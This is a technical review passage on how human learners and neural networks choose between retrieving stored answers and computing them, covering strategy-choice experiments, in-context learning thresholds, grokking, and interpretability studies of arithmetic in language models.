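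In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997), Schunn, Reder and colleagues gave people 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving an answer and calculating it, a procedure that Delaney and colleagues later drew on. People who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to begin answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Half the problems were multiplications and half used an invented operation called sharp, which has the same symbol as Rickard's operation but a different rule. To solve 24 # 36, a participant adds the tens digits (2 + 3 = 5) and the units digits (4 + 6 = 10), multiplies the two sums together and then by 3 to get 150, and gives the last two digits, 50.

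Reder and Ritter had people practise some problems repeatedly, then changed the operator, so someone who knew 24 × 36 might now see 24 # 36. People chose retrieval as often for these switched problems as for practised ones, although they had never learned the answers to the switched problems. The clearest prediction from human research about failure under distribution shift is probably that people should be most likely to misuse retrieval when a new problem shares its conspicuous parts with an old one and differs in a part that barely affects familiarity.

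Schunn and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that people had mistaken 24 # 36 for 24 × 36 and begun to recall the old answer. They showed some problems many times but usually cleared the screen as soon as people had chosen a strategy. People answered these problems on only two of every seven appearances, so they had little chance to store the answers. Yet after the same total time looking at a problem, they chose retrieval as often as they did for problems they always answered.

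| Problem | Stored answer? | Familiar parts? | Expected choice if people test the answer | Expected choice if people judge familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, 24 × 36 | Yes | Yes | Retrieve | Retrieve |
| New numbers, 17 × 29 | No | No | Calculate | Calculate |
| Switched operator, 24 # 36 | No | Yes | Calculate | Retrieve |
| Often seen, seldom answered | Seldom | Yes | Mostly calculate | Retrieve |

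The scoring probably encouraged false attempts at retrieval. In Schunn and colleagues' experiment, a correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation 5. People calculated correctly about nine times in ten, so calculating earned about 4.5 points on average, and trying to retrieve had the higher expected score whenever the chance of success was above about 9 percent. That could make people too ready to choose retrieval overall, but it doesn't explain why they chose it more often for problems they had merely seen more often.

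### Why a changed operator hardly matters

Schunn and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which memory is a network of linked items. Each number, each operator and each whole problem is an item. When a problem appears, activation spreads from its numbers and operator to all the problems linked to them, and each item divides its activation among its links. The activation *A* of the most active problem then sets the probability of choosing retrieval:

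P(retrieve) = N[(A − T) / σ]

*T* is a person's threshold, σ is 45 in the simulations, and N is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value in brackets.

Suppose each number belongs to two practised problems and each operator to nine, and all links are equally strong. In the simulations, each part of a problem starts with 50 units. When 24 × 36 appears, its entry in memory receives 25 units from 24, 25 from 36 and about 5.6 from the multiplication sign. If the operator is switched, as in 24 # 36, the entry for 24 × 36 still receives 50 of those 55.6 units. Someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing retrieval for the practised problem would still have about a 45 percent chance for the switched one. The operator matters greatly for the answer but does little to identify the problem, because so many problems share it.

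This model accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the choices that Reder and Ritter's participants made, and for 82 percent on switched problems alone. A simpler model, in which people chose retrieval more often as the session went on, accounted for 71 percent. Part of the first model's success came from fitting a separate threshold for each person. When Schunn and colleagues scrambled the order of the predictions but kept the thresholds, the model still accounted for 54 percent.

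Brain recordings suggest that the judgement starts very early. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people they analysed, successful retrievals and calculations produced different activity from about 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, well before anyone could give an answer. Only 16 of the 212 problems had switched operators, too few to analyse separately, so the recordings don't show what happens during a false attempt.

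The two accounts may describe different moments in the same process. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early on, and that the information that comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question was familiar enough to start a search. Someone who sees 24 # 36 might then start searching, find nothing convincing and calculate after all, which would make them slower but no less accurate. In Reder and Ritter's task, people who chose retrieval had no time to switch to calculation, so the results show that familiarity causes mistaken attempts at retrieval but not how often people recover from them.

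### Weighing accuracy against time

Neither account says which strategy a person ought to choose. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), start from that question. They define the value of using strategy *s* on a problem as the expected benefit of the result minus the cost of the time it takes:

value(s, problem) = E[U − γ · T]

where *U* is the benefit, *T* is the time and γ is the price of each second. People can't calculate this afresh for every problem, since a full analysis would usually take longer than just using the most accurate strategy. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people instead learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and speed from features they can see, such as the size of the numbers.

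For example, suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each second spent loses half a point. On a practised problem, a person expects retrieval to be 95 percent accurate and take 1 second, and calculation to be 98 percent accurate and take 5 seconds. Retrieval is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 points and calculation 9.8 − 2.5 = 7.3, so the person should retrieve. On a less familiar problem, the person expects 40 percent accuracy from retrieval in 1 second, and 90 percent from calculation in 8 seconds. Calculation is then better, at 5 points to 3.5. If time pressure raises the penalty to 1.5 points per second, retrieval is again the better choice, even though it will usually be wrong.

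The same reasoning could explain perfectionists. If a right answer were worth 200 points, calculating would score higher than remembering even on the practised problem, by 193.5 points to 189.5. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a theorist can explain almost any choice by adjusting the values of accuracy and time afterwards. The theory is easier to test when people have to learn which features matter. In one experiment by Lieder and Griffiths, people learned from limited experience to choose a sorting method that suited each problem. Lieder and Griffiths' model could account for this, but earlier theories could not.

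Features let a learner make a reasonable choice on a problem it has never seen. SCADS can do this only for problem types it already recognises, and some other models learn only which strategy works best on average. But prediction from features can go wrong when the inputs change. If problems containing 24 and 36 have always been easy to remember, a learner might expect 95 percent accuracy from retrieval on 24 # 36 and wrongly choose it, even though it has no stored answer. Researchers have begun to apply the same cost-benefit reasoning to language models, as Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.

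### Strategy choice in a small neural network

Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, rebuilt the 1984 model as a neural network. Its inputs are two numbers from 1 to 5 and an instruction to count up or to add. The network turns each number into a list of learned values, as language models do with tokens, and a gate adjusts how much each number matters for the task. For addition, the network outputs a probability for each possible sum, and these probabilities serve as the distribution of associations.

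The network measures its confidence by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is low when one answer has most of the probability. It is about 1.1 bits for 2 + 1 and 2.5 bits for 3 + 5, using the distributions in the earlier table. When confidence is too low, the network counts on simulated fingers, using the counting it has learned, and then trains on the result. When its confidence in counting is also too low, the program supplies the answer, as a parent might.

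The network reproduces the rise and fall of finger-counting. It adds poorly at first, then uses its fingers more and adds more accurately as its counting improves. Later, finger-counting declines to zero while accuracy approaches 100 percent. Early in training, it tends to answer 3 + 4 with 3 or 4, which are in the problem, with 5, which comes next when counting, or with a number close to 7 because it has miscounted. By the end of 50,000 training steps, it assigns nearly all the probability to 7. If addition practice begins before the network can count well, the two skills interfere with each other for a while.

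Rahman and Shrager use only 25 sums and two strategies for addition. They leave richer strategy choice and the discovery of strategies for later work, and they report no test on sums left out of training. A network that has stopped counting and gets nearly all 25 right could have stored the answers, as Siegler and Shrager's model would lead us to expect. Whether it would start counting again on a new sum depends on whether its confidence would fall, which isn't guaranteed. Attri and Guth's networks grew more confident even about images they could only guess at.

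## What makes a network learn to memorize, to generalize, or both?

Whether a network stores answers or learns the rule behind them depends mostly on how varied the training data are, how long training lasts and how complex each solution is for the network to represent. Researchers usually study this by training small transformers on artificial problems, because they can then calculate exactly what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would answer.

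### Familiar tasks and new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on small prediction problems. Each prompt contains pairs of *x* and *y*, linked by a hidden value *w* so that y = w·x plus some noise, and the model has to predict *y* for the next *x*. Usually, *w* and *x* are lists of eight numbers, and a prompt has up to 16 pairs. Each *w* is one task. The *x* values and the noise are new in every prompt, but *w* always comes from a fixed set during training, and the number of tasks in this set is called the task diversity.

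A memorizing predictor assumes that *w* is one of the training values. It checks how well each stored value fits the prompt and averages them with weights

weight of wᵢ ∝ exp[−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ) / 2σ²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A generalizing predictor assumes that *w* comes from the whole range from which the training values were drawn, here a normal distribution, and estimates it from the prompt alone. When *x* is a single number, the estimate is

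w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

which statisticians call ridge regression. Suppose the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = −0.5, and the noise variance is 0.25:

| Task | Pairs in the prompt | Right answer for x = 3 | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, w = 1 | (1, 0.6) | 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| New, w = 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

On the familiar task, the memorizing predictor does better because one noisy pair is enough to tell *w* = 1 from *w* = −0.5. On the new task, it puts almost all its weight on *w* = 1, the closer of its two stored values. It retrieves a task rather than an answer, since this exact prompt was not in its training data and it still has to multiply *w* by *x*.

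With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalizing predictor. Training on more examples of the same tasks made it memorize more when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it generalize better, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training error.

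The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow compared with how fast the space of possible tasks grows. Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, lowered the threshold. In a smaller model, extra width or depth raised it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar reversal in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Training error falls with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but test error rises as training continues with 10 tasks and falls throughout with 100.

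### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would generalize at all if memorizing gives a lower training error, and looked for an answer that would hold in three settings. The first is the regression problem above. In the second, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the model sees a series of draws and predicts the next. The memorizing predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from, and the generalizing predictor counts the colours drawn so far and makes a small allowance for colours not yet drawn. The third setting is classification. The prompt shows noisy items with labels, then repeats one item without its label, and the model can either remember the label from training or find it in the prompt.

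Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the length of training, and compared each network's predictions with those of the two ideal predictors. Over most of the range, the network's predictions were close to those of one or the other. Networks memorized when there were few tasks and generalized when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first and memorized later, which researchers call transient generalization.

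They describe the network's behaviour as a weighted average:

prediction = p × (memorizing predictor) + (1 − p) × (generalizing predictor)

This is a strategy mixture within each answer. In Rickard's theory of human practice, by contrast, each answer comes from one strategy and only the average over many trials is mixed. The weight *p* depends on the length of training and on the two predictors:

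log[p / (1 − p)] = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

*N* is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training tasks. Multiplying it by γ × N^(1−α) gives the evidence for memorizing accumulated so far. The exponent is below one because networks learn less from each further step.

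The complexity term represents a preference for simple solutions. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data with several standard methods and took the smallest result. They then raised this size to a power β to account for how hard it is for a transformer to implement a complex solution. Unlike the generalizing predictor, the memorizing predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, so its size grows with each task added.

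For example, take α = 0.5, γ = 1, a loss advantage of 0.1 and an extra complexity of 10:

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | Log-odds | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The network generalizes at first because memorizing is complex, but it eventually memorizes because the evidence for memorizing keeps growing while the complexity stays the same. Either doubling the complexity to 20 or halving the loss advantage moves the crossover from 10,000 steps to 40,000, and doing both would move it to 160,000. Adding tasks tends to increase the complexity and also reduce the loss advantage, since the two predictors give increasingly similar answers when many tasks are stored. The theory therefore predicts that the time until memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues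 confirmed this in the urn setting.

They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to checkpoints from 11 training runs in a setting. In regression, the resulting predictions explained on average 97 percent of the variance in the networks' answers. In classification, their average agreement with the networks was 0.92, and in the urn setting the average rank correlation was 0.97. The predictions also fit well for combinations of task diversity and training time that they had left out of the fitting. This is strong evidence that loss and complexity capture most of what matters in these settings, although file size, the measure of complexity used, is only a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer.

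Wider networks memorized more. The theory fits this with a lower β, which gives less weight to the complexity of a long task list. β fell exponentially as the feed-forward layers became wider, but it was estimated by fitting the networks' behaviour, so it describes the effect of width more than it explains it.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory's ability to predict behaviour on new inputs. They modelled the networks' answers on sequences from the training tasks, but not out of distribution. If a network gave memorizing a weight of 0.3 on familiar tasks and the same weight applied to the new task in the regression example, it would answer 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 5.7 = 4.9, where the right answer is 6. But the network might rely less on memorizing when no stored task fits the prompt, a kind of fallback. We can't tell whether this happens from the weight that training produces.

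### Does generalization last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above a threshold number of training tasks, further training only brings a model closer to the generalizing predictor. When they trained a small model for four times as long, up to two million steps, the threshold did not change. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because their networks drifted slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks. This suggests that the threshold may only be the number of tasks above which networks switch to memorizing too late for most experiments to detect.

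*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead explains transient generalization as a form of underfitting. On this account, training always moves the network towards the memorizing solution, but partway there the network has learned only the simplest terms of that solution, which happen to approximate the generalizing one. Raventós and colleagues had considered underfitting and doubted that it was a full explanation. With few tasks, the time at which a model came closest to ridge regression increased in a regular way with the number of tasks. Near the threshold this pattern broke, and models kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

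*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) helps to settle the matter by looking inside the networks. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one of *K* ten-state Markov chains used in training and predicts the next state. A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The transformer can generalize by checking what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or memorize by identifying the chain and using the probabilities it has stored for it.

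Early in training, every network simply predicts states in proportion to how often they have appeared. What it learns next depends on the number of chains:

| Training chains | Later behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes without first learning the general solution |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalizes and continues to do so |

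The generalizing circuit is an induction head. Its first attention layer copies information about each state to the next position, and its second layer uses this to find what followed earlier appearances of the current state. In the sequence A B C A B D A, B followed both earlier appearances of A, so the network predicts B. The memorizing circuit turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code, averages the codes over the sequence and uses the average to identify the chain. Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the average from one chain's sequence and inserting it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

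This second kind of circuit can also generalize if the average has enough capacity to represent all the transition probabilities and training includes enough chains. Finding the circuit therefore doesn't by itself show whether the network is memorizing or generalizing.

The lower threshold comes from competition between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. Whichever predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and therefore more of the training signal, so a small lead grows. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the generalizing circuit alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on 94 chains. Some soon learned to generalize, but others still had not after 50,000 steps,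 so networks with the same design and training data can evidently end up with different strategies.

A race between circuits is hard to describe in terms of loss and complexity alone. Slowing a circuit's formation changes which strategy the network learns, even though the predictor that circuit would eventually produce has the same accuracy and description length. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for this effect only through its fitted constants.

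The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. As the number of chains (K) approaches 7,000, the period of generalization lengthens roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, it would last 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. The 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a different method gives about 5,000. When Gibson and colleagues removed one hidden layer from the part of a simplified model that turns the average into predictions, the number of chains the network could usefully memorize fell tenfold.

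So generalization can probably be permanent for a network of a given size, but a larger network might memorize what a smaller one cannot. These thresholds are hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

### Strategies that compete and share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that one strategy can help another develop before replacing it. They trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after two labelled examples, one of which always belonged to the same class as that character. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example (in-context learning) or remember it from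 earlier training.

Swapping labels in the prompt shows whether a network copies them from the prompt or uses the ones it learned in training. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25, and the prompt now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. The network will output 25 for X if it copies from the prompt, and 24 if it uses what it learned. Early in training the network copied, but after tens of millions of sequences it relied on the labels it had learned. Accuracy on ordinary training sequences would not reveal this change, because both strategies give the right answer on them.

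The later strategy was a hybrid, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had learned to recognise the right label among those in the prompt, but not to recall it unaided. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance.

The two strategies used nearly the same second layer, which selects a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The main change was in the first layer, where attention heads at first passed information from each character to the label after it, but later each position mainly attended to itself. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training.

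This sharing also explains why copying appears at all. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels between prompts so that only copying could work. The network struggled to learn, but learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using remembered labels. Copying was therefore easier to learn when another strategy was also available. Yet a network that had already fully learned to use remembered labels never began to copy, even when its training data allowed it. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

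They reproduced the pattern with a small mathematical model. In simplified form, training minimizes

(copying error + μ) × (remembering error) + c × (overlap between the two)

The two errors depend on some of the same numbers, so progress on one strategy helps the other. Copying has fewer parts to learn, so it improves faster at first. But if μ is above zero, the product can reach zero only through perfect remembering, and the overlap penalty then eliminates copying.

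If μ is zero, perfect copying is just as good, and the faster strategy persists. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They had been showing different drawings of the same character in the prompt and in the question. When they used the identical drawing in both, which makes matching easier, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

The network's design can also matter. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used a similar character task to compare an ordinary 12-layer model with models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. After equal training, the growing and looped models were better at learning from the prompt and worse at recalling labels from training.

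### When memorization comes first

Some networks memorize first and generalize later. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2021, a network first gets all its training examples right but does poorly on others. Long after its training accuracy has stopped improving, its test accuracy rises to 100 percent.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied this mainly with addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Their explanation relies on weight decay, which penalizes large weights. A network lowers its training error by giving more confident answers, but this usually takes larger weights. Training therefore favours efficient circuits, which give equally confident answers with smaller weights.

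A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores, while a rule needs the same weights for any number of examples. Suppose that storing one sum adds one unit to the total size of the weights and the rule takes 1,500 units. The rule is then more efficient once there are more than 1,500 sums. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. For grokking to happen, the network must also learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes. Once it has memorized the examples, training gradually shifts it to the rule, which gives the same answers on those examples with smaller weights.

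Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with images, to measure how large the weights must be to memorize a dataset. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When this subset was below the critical size, the networks went back to memorizing, and their test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The result shows that a network can lose a rule just because its training data has become narrower, even if none of that data contradicts the rule.

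A network trained on a dataset close to the critical size may end up both memorizing and generalizing. Of 200 networks trained on such datasets, at least six generalized only partially by the end of training, including one that reached 83 percent test accuracy.

Efficiency under weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the standard training method, also tends toward efficient solutions. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds a delayed, sudden fall in test error even in linear networks that cannot memorize their training data. The term "grokking" may therefore cover several processes that produce a similar delayed improvement on test data.

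The amount of data strongly affects how long grokking takes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made generalization begin about four times sooner, compared with about 1.2 times sooner for doubling the width. Varma and colleagues note that the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so the fourfold effect of doubling the data can hold only over a limited range.

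The same trade-off between loss and complexity can explain how both grokking and transient generalization end, even though they look like opposites. In grokking, both solutions fit the training examples perfectly, so memorizing has little or no loss advantage and the network eventually settles on the less complex solution. In Wurgaft and colleagues' settings, memorizing keeps its loss advantage because a network that has memorized the training tasks needs less information from the prompt. The trade-off doesn't explain why grokking networks memorize first, which depends on how quickly they learn each solution.

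### What happens to the old strategy

People who practise arithmetic usually compute answers at first and later retrieve them from memory. Networks can start with either strategy and may later switch to the other.

| Learner | Early strategy | Later strategy | What happens to the early strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person practising arithmetic | Computation | Retrieval | Remains available, though slow and sometimes unreliable |
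| Network that groks | Memorizing | Rule | Weakens, and can return if the training data shrink |
| Transformer with a middling number of tasks | Generalizing | Memorizing | Loses its influence, and new tasks suffer |
| Singh and colleagues' transformer | Copying from the prompt | Recognising a stored label | Fades, but leaves behind a layer that the later strategy uses |

In Logan's theory, practice leaves a person's algorithm intact. But a network stores everything in one set of weights, and training changes those weights whenever doing so lowers the loss, so part of a circuit for computation may be reused for retrieval. A network that once handled new inputs well may therefore lose that ability, and a test of generalization early in training may be a poor predictor of how the finished model generalizes.

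### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A network can both memorize and generalize when a task calls for both. However, Farné and colleagues show that a simple linear learner cannot do both well in the Rules-and-Facts model, where coin flips determine a share ε of the training labels and the rest follow a rule. The learner adds up weighted features of the input, so changing the weights to fit an exception also disturbs its answers on other inputs.

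Kernel regression can do better. It answers by comparing an input with all the training examples, using a function called a kernel, K(ρ), to turn the correlation ρ between two inputs into a similarity score. In Farné and colleagues' model, inputs have a great many random features, so two different inputs have a correlation close to 0, while an input has a correlation of exactly 1 with itself. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

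rule part = K′(0)

memory part = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The rule part is how steeply similarity rises with correlation when correlation is small, and it lets the learner combine weak evidence from many examples. The memory part is the extra similarity that an input has only with itself. The learner can use it to store an exception without affecting other inputs, much like an entry in a lookup table. The linear learner has K(ρ) = ρ, so its memory part is zero.

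Regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions that includes weight decay, also affects the balance. With almost none, any kernel with a memory part above zero recalls every exception, but the rule may suffer. For learners that minimize squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the strength that gives the best performance on the rule:

best strength = (rule part) × [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − (memory part)

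or practically zero if the result is negative. With 10 percent exceptions, the expression in square brackets is about 0.94. For a rule part of 1, this gives:

| Memory part | Best strength | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | As good as this method allows | Forgets some |
| 0.94 | Practically zero | As good as this method allows | Recalls all |
| 2 | Practically zero | Worse | Recalls all |

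A well-chosen kernel can therefore remember every exception without learning the rule any less well. With 10 percent exceptions and about 2.2 training examples per input feature, the best kernels got 20.8 percent of new cases wrong, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1 percent. The difference matters more with larger datasets, because once there is plenty of data, quadrupling it halves the error of these kernel learners but cuts the error of an ideal learner to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could match the ideal rate and still remember the exceptions.

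Unlike kernels, which stay fixed during training, neural networks learn their own representations of the input. To test whether this helps, Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs and added 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels, a fifth of the training set. They then froze each network's internal representation and refitted only the final layer with different amounts of regularization. With a random, untrained representation, the network that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With the representation learned by a four-layer network, the best network made fewer mistakes on new cats and dogs and still reproduced every car label. Testing only on new inputs would not have shown that it had memorized the car labels, because a network that had discarded them might have done equally well on the animals.

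## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic or recalls a fact?

A general-purpose language model's training text is too large and varied for researchers to work out what an ideal memorizer would answer, so they look inside the model. They form a hypothesis about what some part contributes to an answer, change that part's activity, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Using this method on arithmetic, they have found neither a table of whole sums nor the carrying procedure that schools teach.

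### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "36+59=". Single neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers, made of 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They then mapped which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

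The model uses two main paths to add 36 and 59 and get 95. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. This feature activates another for sums ending in 5.

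The model doesn't need to carry, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the size estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. If the estimate missed by a little more than five, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten, as happens when a pupil forgets to carry.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and the size estimate hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it output 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so the explanation is only roughly right.

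The lookup feature is also active in text with no plus sign. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. So the model has stored a one-digit sum and uses it as a step in many computations, just as the carrying procedure relies on a memorized table.

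When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they found the same features active as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Psychologists worry that people who report remembering an answer may have counted very fast, and a language model's account of its own strategy looks like even weaker evidence of how it reached an answer.

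Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Their substitute features also reproduce the original model imperfectly. The addition example shows that this mechanism exists in one model, but not how much of that model's arithmetic it explains.

### Many neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied the mechanism on many arithmetic problems in four open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. For example, they gave a model 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on 21 + 17, and measured how far the output moved from the first answer towards the second. The components with large effects make up the circuit for the task.

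In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer at that position. Nikankin and colleagues tested this circuit of heads and layers only on problems that the model normally gets right. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit preserved 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score it gives the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce the answer.

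Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even first number or to a result with a certain remainder. An active neuron can slightly raise the scores of answers that fit its pattern. This simplified example shows how three such neurons could pick out the answer to 226 − 68:

| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
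|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total support | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No single neuron identifies 158, but together they raise its probability. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

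The researchers tested whether the neurons cause right answers by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons matched to an individual problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unmatched ones. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 matched neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This is strong evidence that the neurons help produce right answers. The categories are less certain, because the researchers chose them by eye and accepted a match when the overlap was above 60 percent.

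They had expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching neurons, but the problems it got wrong had more of them on average. In those problems, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than in the problems it solved. Counting the rules that apply to a problem would therefore be a poor way to predict whether the model will solve it.

The bag of heuristics also developed differently from the rule that a grokking network learns, which replaces memorization late in training. Pythia already relied on heuristic neurons when it first did arithmetic well, at about training step 23,000 of 143,000. The final set of heuristics formed gradually, with no sign that it had replaced another mechanism.

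### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they could approximate the internal state for a number *a* by

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term places the number on a line according to its size. Each value of *T* adds a dial with *T* positions, on which the number goes round and round as it grows. A line and a circle together make a helix.

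To add two numbers on a dial, it is enough to add their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Positions on dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line then rules out 195. The smaller dials make the method less sensitive to noise. The 100-position dial already gives the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the 10-position dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use dials because adding along the line alone would be less accurate.

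They tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then patching in its internal state for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix approximation instead raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much, and a standard statistical approximation raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the model's state did about as much harm as removing the whole state. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, however, the helix recovered only 66 percent of the effect and did worse than the standard approximation, so GPT-J must also represent something else about numbers.

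In GPT-J, attention heads first bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. One percent of the model's neurons could solve 80 percent of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix, performance fell to about 75 percent of that level.

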